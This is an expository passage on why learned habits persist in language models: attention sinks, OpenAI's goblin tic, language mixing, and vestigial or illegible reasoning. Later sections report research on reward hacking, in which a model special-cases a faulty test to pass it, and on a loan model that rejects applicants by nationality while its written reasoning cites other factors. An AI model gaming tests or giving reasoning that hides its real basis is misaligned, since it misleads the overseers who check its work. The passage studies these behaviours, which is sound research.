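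Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They suggest that the first token usually becomes a sink because every later token can attend to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text, which has the smallest value of all the tokens. They also found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion weights and 78% in the one with 405 billion give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

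Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in the model's internal representation of a token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports up to four of them among about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. They always appeared at the same two positions within a token's representation, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the first token's representation suddenly grows at around layer 2 of this model, where heads also start attending to it.

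In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain the connection. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model rescales every token's representation to a standard length. If a few entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero. Later layers then receive nearly the same representation of the first token whatever word it is, and attention heads can learn to direct their attention to this constant.

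### Removing the token or the activations

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens, and then tried replacing a few of these with the first four tokens of the text. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Model | Recent tokens only | First four tokens and recent ones |
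|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5,158 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 |

The first row comes from a single book and the others from a larger collection. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Llama-2-13B's first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. The model therefore needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which tokens they were.

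The example above shows why removing the first token can do so much damage. Without it, each of the other 99 tokens gets a weight of 1/99, and the head's output becomes 12 times larger. Many heads that had contributed almost nothing now add unwanted output at the same time, in amounts the model rarely encountered in training. Deleting one of those heads instead of the token might do no harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the first token may be important to the whole model even if many of the heads that attend to it are dispensable.

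Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in two ways at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

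The model thus depends on these numbers being large but not on how they vary from text to text. Replacing a component with its average usually removes the information it carries, but a massive activation is nearly constant, so this replacement barely changes it. A researcher who tried only this replacement would wrongly conclude that the activations don't matter.

### When sinks form

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models with about 60 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew stronger. By the end, the first token received more than 30% of the attention in 18% of heads.

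Attention sinks formed later and were weaker when the learning rate was lower. They disappeared when the models trained for the same number of steps on much less data. Moderate weight decay did not suppress them. The share of heads with sinks was 15% without weight decay and 41% at a strong setting of 0.5, although the loss was slightly higher at that setting. Only an extreme setting removed the sinks, and it also stopped the model from learning properly.

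The training data influence which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed in the first position and became stronger. When they randomised the first two tokens, it moved mostly to the second. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every text, that token became the sink.

Credit by chance cannot easily explain why attention sinks appear so regularly. A component that spreads by luck should be missing from some runs, as the quirk in the six-state example is. But Gu and colleagues found sinks in every model family they examined, including a Pythia model with only 14 million weights. Something about the architecture and the task consistently pushes training towards sinks.

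The timing tracks how strong the sinks were, not how much worse the models would have performed without them, so it does not show when the models came to depend on sinks. Ablating the first token at successive training checkpoints would measure that dependence.

### Training without sinks

Several changes to the architecture allow a model to do without sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) divides them into those that give the model an explicit substitute and those that try to remove the cause. Gu and colleagues tested both kinds in their small models:

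| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, with weights that add up to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, with independent weights | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The sigmoid function turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. The last two rows show that sinks depend on the requirement that the weights add up to 1, not on the softmax function itself. In the second row, the sink moved to the extra key in 73% of heads. The extra key replaces the first token as the sink but doesn't remove the need for one.

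At the larger scale of a billion parameters, the model with independent sigmoid attention weights had a slightly higher loss than the softmax model (3.10 compared with 3.07), and it had sinks in 2.5% of heads instead of 45.1%. Similarly, when Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, massive activations disappeared and the model performed as well as the standard one.

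A model may not learn to use an alternative even when it has one. Xiao and colleagues added 1 to the softmax denominator in a model with 160 million parameters, so that a head's attention weights could add up to less than 1. The model still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 18.01 with the first four tokens in the cache and 29,214 with none of them, whereas the perplexity of an ordinary model of the same size rose only from 18.05 to 27.87.

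Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a more direct remedy at Alibaba's Qwen team. They multiplied each head's output *Y* by a gate:

*Y*′ = *Y* × σ(*XW*)

Here *X* is the current token's representation, *W* contains learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. When a head finds nothing relevant, a gate near zero can suppress its output without a sink. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion weights, each trained on 400 billion tokens:

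| Version | Attention on the first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Gates shared between heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gates that stay between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Extra capacity does not explain the improvement. Adding the same number of weights as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. In a smaller comparison between two models with 1.7 billion weights each, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without.

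Removing sinks also does not account for all of the improvement. The best gate lowered perplexity by 0.265. Gates that never fell below 0.5 achieved nearly half of that reduction while leaving the sink almost unchanged, and gates shared between heads achieved 85% of it with 30.1% of attention still on the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets each head compute a wider range of functions.

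The gated and ungated models differed most when Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended them to texts longer than any in training. On a test of long-context tasks, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers adjusted how the models represent position, the scores at 128,000 tokens were 58.8 and 31.7. They suggest that the adjustment disrupted the sinks, while the gates continued to work. If so, sinks did the ungated model little harm under its training conditions but made it harder to adapt.

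Later work supports the main result. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports weaker sinks and smaller massive activations in a gated version of Pythia with 410 million weights. Earlier work had suggested why the two occur together. When many later tokens attend to the first, their gradients all pass back through its value, and this concentrated pressure may produce the massive activations. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, gates weaken that pressure. However, sinks and massive activations need not occur together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either on its own without making the model worse at predicting text.

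These results may not extend to the newest models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence for gating covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens and models of up to 15 billion weights, and that deployed models now use different architectures and longer texts.

### Adding gates to a finished model

A gated model that performs well without sinks shows that predicting text does not require them, but an equally good solution without sinks may not exist in the original architecture, which has no gates to take over their function. Adding gates is like adding a column to the table in the six-state example and finding a high reward there, in a state that training could not have reached before.

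Researchers could test for lock-in in the larger space of gated models by adding gates to a trained model without changing its outputs. If all the gate's weights are zero, the gate equals 0.5 everywhere, and doubling the weights that read the head's output then gives exactly the original model. Every ungated model is therefore also a gated one. Researchers could then continue training the converted model and compare it with a model that had gates from the start and with an ungated model given the same extra training. If the sinks persisted and the converted model's performance stayed below that of the model with gates from the start, this would be evidence that the sinks were locked in.

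*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports something close to the first part of this test. It used fine-tuning to add gated attention to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and these models did worse on five benchmarks than models fine-tuned with the paper's own method for limiting the effects of sinks. This might be because sinks are hard to replace once a model depends on them, or because the fine-tuning was too short for the new gates to become useful, and comparing two fine-tuning methods cannot show which.

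Ordinary further training has little effect on sinks. Gu and colleagues compared four models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads with sinks went from 92.5% to 92.9%, and the largest change was a fall from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. This is weak evidence about whether sinks are locked in, because nothing in that training penalised sinks or provided a substitute for them.

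### By-product or useful mechanism?

Xiao and colleagues regard sinks as a by-product of softmax, which forces heads to put unneeded attention somewhere. Gu and colleagues largely agree, comparing the sink to a bias that stores surplus attention without contributing to the output. Their sigmoid experiments support this view.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks do something useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to tell apart. Attention that goes to a sink mixes in almost nothing. To make this precise, they derived a limit on how much a small change to token *i* at the input can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

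effect ≤ *C*ᴸ × Σ(paths from *i* to *j*) (product of the attention weights along the path)

*C* limits how much one layer can magnify a change. At each layer, a path can stay on the same token or move to another. In a single-headed model, a path that moves between tokens three times, with an attention weight of 0.1 each time, contributes 0.1³, or one thousandth. If a sink takes 90% of the attention, each weight falls to 0.01 and the contribution falls to one millionth.

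Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a text, for instance from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. But Gemma was trained with that marker, so the experiment may partly measure the disruption from removing it.

Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models do have stronger sinks. Gu and colleagues found such a trend in only one of the families they examined, but they counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token over 30% of its attention, and by that measure 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B already had one. To test the second prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million weights on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained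 on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces had many. The losses were comparable, so a softmax model can predict short texts well without sinks.

Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. The gated models are evidence against this, since they did better on long texts with few sinks. Their results are still consistent with the idea that models need to limit mixing, because a gate near zero also prevents a head from adding information. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) limits the claim of necessity to softmax models on tasks that depend on a trigger, like the apostrophe head's task. If that claim holds, sinks are worth having in a softmax model on such tasks, and there is no better solution that training failed to find.

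The two views are therefore largely compatible. Softmax creates the need for a way to switch heads off, and a sink meets that need.

### Dependence without proof of lock-in

The evidence firmly establishes only the last of the three steps of lock-in, that the model depends on sinks. It does not support the first, because sinks form too regularly to be an accident of credit assignment and may reduce the loss from the moment they appear.

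Good evidence supports the second step, entanglement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks of a model add the massive activations, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding nearly equal numbers of the opposite sign. The late blocks have evidently adapted to what the early ones do. But this doesn't show that the massive activations were ever idle, because both sets of blocks could have developed together.

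A model can also come to depend on a particular token that it could have done without. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with a fixed marker at the start of every text and another without it. Both reached a loss of 2.69. Without the marker, the first model's loss rose to 7.56, while the second's was 2.70. The models had the same architecture, so in this case the original search space contained an equally good solution that didn't need the marker.

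Even this is not yet lock-in, because the marker was present in every training text and no update discouraged the model from relying on it. The experiment still needed is to continue training the first model on texts without the marker. Since a sink can form on almost any token in the first position, the model might well recover quickly.

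## Persistent habits in reinforcement-trained language models

Habits of wording are easier to notice than attention sinks because they appear in a language model's text. Some have persisted in later models, which makes them candidates for lock-in, though the best-documented one has simpler explanations. Habits in reasoning text, which many models write before they answer, are harder to judge because removing that text often lowers accuracy.

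### Goblins in ChatGPT

Late in 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

Most of the mentions came from Nerdy, a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, with instructions for the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average of all other responses.

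OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach a model a personality, with a reward for responses that matched its style. Its researchers compared attempts at the same task that mentioned goblins or gremlins with attempts that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the attempts that mentioned them.

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, but the comparison alone does not establish that the words themselves raised the score. The reward may instead have favored playfulness, with goblins appearing more often only because playful answers tend to mention them. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself affected the score.

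The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced with and without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in the other.

OpenAI also reused the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers word for word. Researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

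Fine-tuning a model on a selected sample of an earlier model's outputs can make a word more frequent, whereas a random sample should leave its frequency unchanged on average. Suppose that 2% of outputs mention goblins and that the selection keeps these outputs twice as often as others. About 3.9% of the fine-tuning examples then mention goblins. If the next model matches that rate and the same selection is applied again, the figure rises to 7.5%, and after another round to 14%.

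### Why the goblins stayed

Continued reward explains the habit of mentioning goblins in Nerdy answers. In other answers, training neither rewarded nor discouraged the word, and OpenAI describes a single mention as harmless or even charming. Fine-tuning on recycled answers then reinforced the habit, because a model has a lower loss when it reproduces the goblins in its examples.

All of this can be explained without usefulness or lock-in. OpenAI did not report whether answers without creatures were worse at the task, so the audit includes no ablation. An ablation would be easy to run on GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the goblins and published a command that removes it. Researchers could give the model the same programming tasks with and without the instruction. Equal performance would rule out lock-in.

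Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did after the change, which at first seems to show a persistent habit.

Both shifts have ordinary causes. If former Nerdy users had begun to see goblins mentioned as often as other users did, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% with no change in the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the habit, and its fine-tuning data still contained the creature words. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data. Its audit ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not measure the habit in a model trained entirely after those changes.

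### Reasoning that outlives its purpose

Reasoning text could be a more important case, because models write so much of it. Melanie Mitchell, who helped design the Royal Road experiments, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that reasoning improves performance, but the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph suggests that much of a model's reasoning text is left over from training, which strengthened it only because it accompanied good answers. He had previously expected reinforcement learning to make reasoning efficient, so that every token helped.

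His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a chat model with 7 billion weights to judge invented loan applications. Under a hidden rule, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each application. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, a valid one up to 0.5, and proper formatting, including a section of reasoning, up to another 0.5.

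The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor, though 43.9% of responses mentioned the applicant's nationality (compared with 42.8% before training), mostly when summarizing the application. The model instead justified its decisions with other facts, which it judged differently depending on nationality. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it treated the same yearly shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

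In Biddulph's explanation, the model approves some Canadians by chance early in training, after reasoning that has nothing to do with nationality. Each update strengthens both the decision and the reasoning before it. Meanwhile, the network learns to recognise from the application which answer earns reward. Once it can do that, better reasoning no longer earns more reward than worse reasoning, so training stops improving the reasoning. He suggests that the model permanently keeps whatever mixture of reasoning it writes at that point.

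A second set of experiments by Arditi and colleagues supports the first step in this account. They replaced the nationality rule with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation or income. For each rule, they checked whether the untrained model's answers were more often correct when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. As credit by co-occurrence predicts, training tended to make the model use the attribute in its reasoning more often if they were, and less often if they were less accurate.

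The changes were small, however, and another language model judged whether the reasoning had used an attribute. This judgment is difficult when the text lists several facts without identifying the important one. Arditi and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### How much the loan model needs its reasoning

To test whether the reasoning was vestigial, Arditi forced the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports the results:

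| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the model can do most of the task without its reasoning, and he attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar situation. But half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. Without its reasoning, the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. The 8-point gap between the two sets of instructions suggests that unfamiliarity caused some of the drop, but on this evidence the model's accuracy depends at least partly on the reasoning text.

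Another test indicates a stronger dependence. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality, kept the old reasoning, and asked for a new recommendation. A model that based its decision on the application alone would have reversed every recommendation, but about 85% stayed the same.

When the researchers let the model add to the old reasoning before deciding, about 75% of its decisions stayed the same. In one case, it added a sentence that reversed the argument and then changed its recommendation. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% of its decisions stayed the same. The hints that determine the decision therefore seem to be spread through the text.

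One reader of the experiment proposed in a comment that the model can recognise nationality directly but follows its reasoning when the two conflict, which would reconcile these results. On this account, the model decides based on the applicant's nationality, writes an excuse for the decision, and then takes its final answer from the excuse, which is a convenient and reliable guide. The excuse never conflicts with the nationality in training, so no update teaches the model to prefer the nationality. The reader called this dependence on the excuse fragile and expected longer or more varied training to remove it.

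The loan model comes closer to lock-in than the goblins do. Its excuses probably began as incidental text, but its recommendations came to depend on them, and removing them now lowers accuracy. An equally good solution without the excuses almost certainly exists, since the rule requires the model to recognise only one word. That solution also looks easy to reach, because the model already answers correctly about four times in five without any reasoning. Further training could reinforce those correct answers, though nobody has reported trying it.

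The formatting reward also complicates the example because it reinforced writing some reasoning, whether or not the reasoning helped. That explains why the text is present, so only its contents could be vestigial.

Nothing in the loan experiment penalised useless text. A reader commenting on Biddulph's essay expected a length penalty to eliminate most of it, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. He had already noted that a model that wrote only what it needed would eventually write nothing on such a simple task. If a length penalty removed the text without lowering accuracy, that would mean the text had persisted because it was harmless.

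There is also some evidence that reasoning does not stay fixed once a model has learned a task. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning peaks and then shrinks as models learn, so at least some of it disappears when it is no longer needed.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows that training can strengthen unwanted reasoning even when every answer is correct. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with tests for the finished program, one of which was wrong. A program that solved the problem properly would fail that test, and the only way to pass it was to treat its input as a special case.

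The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. They generated ten solutions to each problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more than before, although it had seen no dishonest solutions in training. Training it on the same examples with the instruction left in led to less cheating. Training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on dishonest ones, though a reader objected that these two conditions are not directly comparable because only one includes the instruction.

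The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognised that one of the tests was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case but then wrote the correct program. Training strengthened these thoughts along with the program, and without the instruction that would have accounted for them, they became part of the model's ordinary approach.

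The researchers checked whether the effect was specific to GPT-4o-mini by training other models on its examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start, cheated less. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

The experiment lacked the most useful control, training on the programs without the reasoning. Several readers suggested this control, and most of them expected the effect to disappear. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Both methods share the relevant property of strengthening every token of a chosen response, but reinforcement learning would keep sampling new solutions and could correct the habit later.

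The unwanted reasoning in the examples is unnecessary, because writing a correct program does not require thinking about cheating. Some readers proposed continuing the training on honest solutions only. One of them expected cheating to eventually fall below its original level, which would mean the habit was temporary.

### Switching between languages

Some reasoning models switch between English and Chinese partway through a solution. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured this habit in two families of models. They gave each model 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted the share of problems in which it switched:

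| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human-written examples and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also reinforcement learning on checked answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Also reinforcement learning on checked answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human-written examples and human preferences | 8.4% |
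| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Also a reward for using one language | 27.1% |

Switching between languages was common mainly in models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers. It also became more frequent during such training in a smaller model that Li and colleagues studied. Attempts that mixed languages were correct more often than other attempts at the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. The switching did not necessarily help, since those attempts may have been better for another reason.

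DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to stop R1 from mixing languages by adding a reward for keeping to one, and Li and colleagues cite its finding that accuracy then fell. This result is more informative than an ablation of the finished model because R1 could readapt during training. The drop could mean that mixing languages is better, or that training missed an equally good solution in one language. In tests by Li and colleagues, R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero, even though only R1 had been trained with the reward. They suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token.

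Li and colleagues also prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from switching between languages by blocking every token of the other language as it wrote. When they restricted it to Chinese, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 correct answers. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0017).

The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model did better on these questions in Chinese but still switched to English out of habit, perhaps because training had rewarded switching on other problems.

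Li and colleagues separated good switches from bad ones by blocking or forcing one switch at a time and recording whether the final answer changed. They then trained a small network to predict the outcome from the model's internal activity, and used it to permit, block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on the 500 problems and by 2.92 on the examination questions. Both gains varied considerably between repetitions, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points, but they suggest that the model's own habit of switching is not optimal.

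Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss from blocking language mixing may come from the restriction itself. They also cite an earlier experiment on logic puzzles that found mixing harmful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, so simply comparing mixed and unmixed solutions can make the habit look worse than it is.

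### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some models write reasoning that breaks down into unrelated words and fragments, then return to normal prose for the answer. In a comparison of 14 models on difficult science questions, all ten reasoning models except the six Claude models sometimes did this. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero derive, almost never did, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the habit.

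The unreadable text appears to help the model answer correctly. Cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became unreadable, and making the model answer at once, increased the number of wrong answers by 36%. However, the cut also removed any later readable passages and the model's final steps towards a conclusion, so the increase reflects the loss of all the remaining reasoning, not just the unreadable text.

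Across 100 complete attempts by QwQ at each question, however, the average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.061, which accounts for less than half of 1% of the variation in success. The model already writes readable solutions that succeed about as often as its unreadable ones.

If so, the unreadable style is unlikely to be locked in. The model already samples readable solutions often, so training wouldn't have to discover an alternative or cross a region of lower reward. A small reward for legibility should be enough to favour them. The Claude models also performed well with readable reasoning, but they differ from the others in too many ways to be a good control.

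### What happens when you block "wait"

Many reasoning models write "wait" and then check or revise what they have just written. This habit might be useful, idle or locked in. Blocking the word is easy, but the result would be hard to interpret.

If accuracy falls when a researcher blocks the word "wait", the model may have learned to reconsider its work only after writing that word. This would be entanglement with an arbitrary word, since "however" would have served equally well if training had favoured it. Alternatively, accuracy may depend on the ability to stop and reconsider, which blocking the word may have prevented. Reconsidering does seem to be valuable, since *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that strong models often recover when researchers start them off with incorrect reasoning.

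If accuracy does not fall, the model may have kept the habit but replaced "wait" with "hold on". The test would then show only that the model does not need that particular word.

The language experiment has the same problem. Li and colleagues found that their model inserted English into its Chinese reasoning, including phrases such as "wait a minute", technical terms and the heading for the final answer. Restricting the model to Chinese blocked all of these at once. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore reflect the model losing a familiar cue to check its work, rather than any advantage of English for mathematics.

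Deleting reasoning text removes its meaning and leaves the model less computation, because a model computes something new each time it writes a token. The deletion may also remove cues that later steps have adapted to.

Other tests can separate some of these effects. According to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, the benefit of partial reasoning comes mainly from relevant content, not from its length or general style. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that paraphrases the reasoning. If the model then fails, it was relying on the exact wording.

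Like any other ablation, even a perfect deletion of "wait" would not show whether the word is the best possible cue or an accident of training. If later steps depend on the word, deleting it will lower accuracy in either case.

### Training models without reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained models that never wrote any reasoning. They used a model with 3 billion weights and 40 kinds of automatically scored puzzles.

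They first measured how far the answer depended on the reasoning. After a model had written *T* tokens of reasoning and answered, they cut the reasoning short after each token *k* and calculated the probability *p*ₖ that the model would now give the same answer. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning, is

CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the probability with all *T* tokens in place, the sum runs over every cut, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as afterwards, CIR is zero. If its probability stays at 0.5 until the last token and then jumps to 1, CIR is about 0.22, using natural logarithms.

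Reinforcement learning lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it finished below 0.1. On those tasks, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. On one of them, which required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the steps.

Yu and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning alone was enough to determine the answer. A second language model tried to answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the two answers agreed. This score fell on 17 tasks. Both scores after training correlated with their values before training, so reasoning that started out idle or vague tended to stay that way.

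For the comparison with models trained to answer at once, Yu and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the other training settings the same. Combining this test with the ablation gives four possible results:

| | Trained without reasoning, about as accurate | Trained without reasoning, less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer hardly depends on the reasoning** | Idle text | Text that helped the model learn and then became idle |
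| **Answer depends on the reasoning** | Possible lock-in | Useful reasoning |

On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models trained without reasoning were slightly more accurate, by an average of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning was idle on these tasks, so it was not locked in.

On the remaining tasks, reasoning was useful on average, and the models trained to reason did better by 0.18. Some of these tasks could still belong in the cell for possible lock-in, because a large benefit on most tasks would hide a few where reasoning was necessary to the finished model but brought no overall gain. The group also includes tasks on which the reasoning was sufficient for another model but had little effect on the answer.

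A model whose reasoning has little effect on its answers can also solve tasks poorly without the first problem causing the second. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy stopped improving at about 0.3. They then started again from the original model, but before reinforcement learning they showed it examples of a stronger model's reasoning without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Accuracy also rose, to between roughly 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger numbers of examples.

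Ordinary training had therefore missed a better solution. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model could not reliably produce useful reasoning by itself, so training had little of it to reinforce. A lack of successful attempts similarly blocked learning in Prakash and Buvanesh's maze experiment. The idle text was probably not the obstacle, since the answers hardly depended on it. But the examples also taught the model new methods, so the gain does not show how much an unaided search could have achieved.

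Yu and colleagues also made reasoning matter without any examples, by adding either CIR or the sufficiency score to the reward. Both scores generally rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. A reward based only on answers can therefore be equal for idle and useful reasoning, in which case it does not favor either during training.

### Retraining a model that has the habit

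Yu and colleagues started with the original model when they trained models without reasoning, not with one that had already learned to reason. A remove-and-retrain test is therefore still missing, in which researchers would block the habit in the finished model and continue reinforcement learning.

QwQ-32B-Preview would be a suitable model for testing whether language mixing is locked in, because restricting it to Chinese is known to lower its accuracy by 5.6 points. Researchers could block English in one copy during further training and the final test, and give an unrestricted copy the same amount of extra training. If the two copies became equally accurate, the original loss would have come from a dependence that training could undo. If the restricted copy stayed behind, researchers would also need a model trained by reinforcement learning in Chinese from the start. If that model did as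 well as the unrestricted copy, the habit would be locked in. If it also fell behind, mixing languages would probably be useful in its own right.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) gives a reason to expect at least partial recovery. Adding more English reasoning to the training data improved models' mathematics and barely changed how often they reasoned in the intended language. Models can therefore transfer some of what they learn in English to reasoning in another language. The experiment does not compare reasoning in one language with reasoning that mixes languages, so the two may still differ in accuracy.

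Several details could spoil such a test. A penalty for moving away from a reference model that has the habit would discourage the change. If blocking a phrase shortened the reasoning, the restricted copy would need extra tokens to do the same amount of computation. The researchers would also have to look for substitutes, since a model that recovers its accuracy by replacing "wait" with "hold on" has kept the habit.
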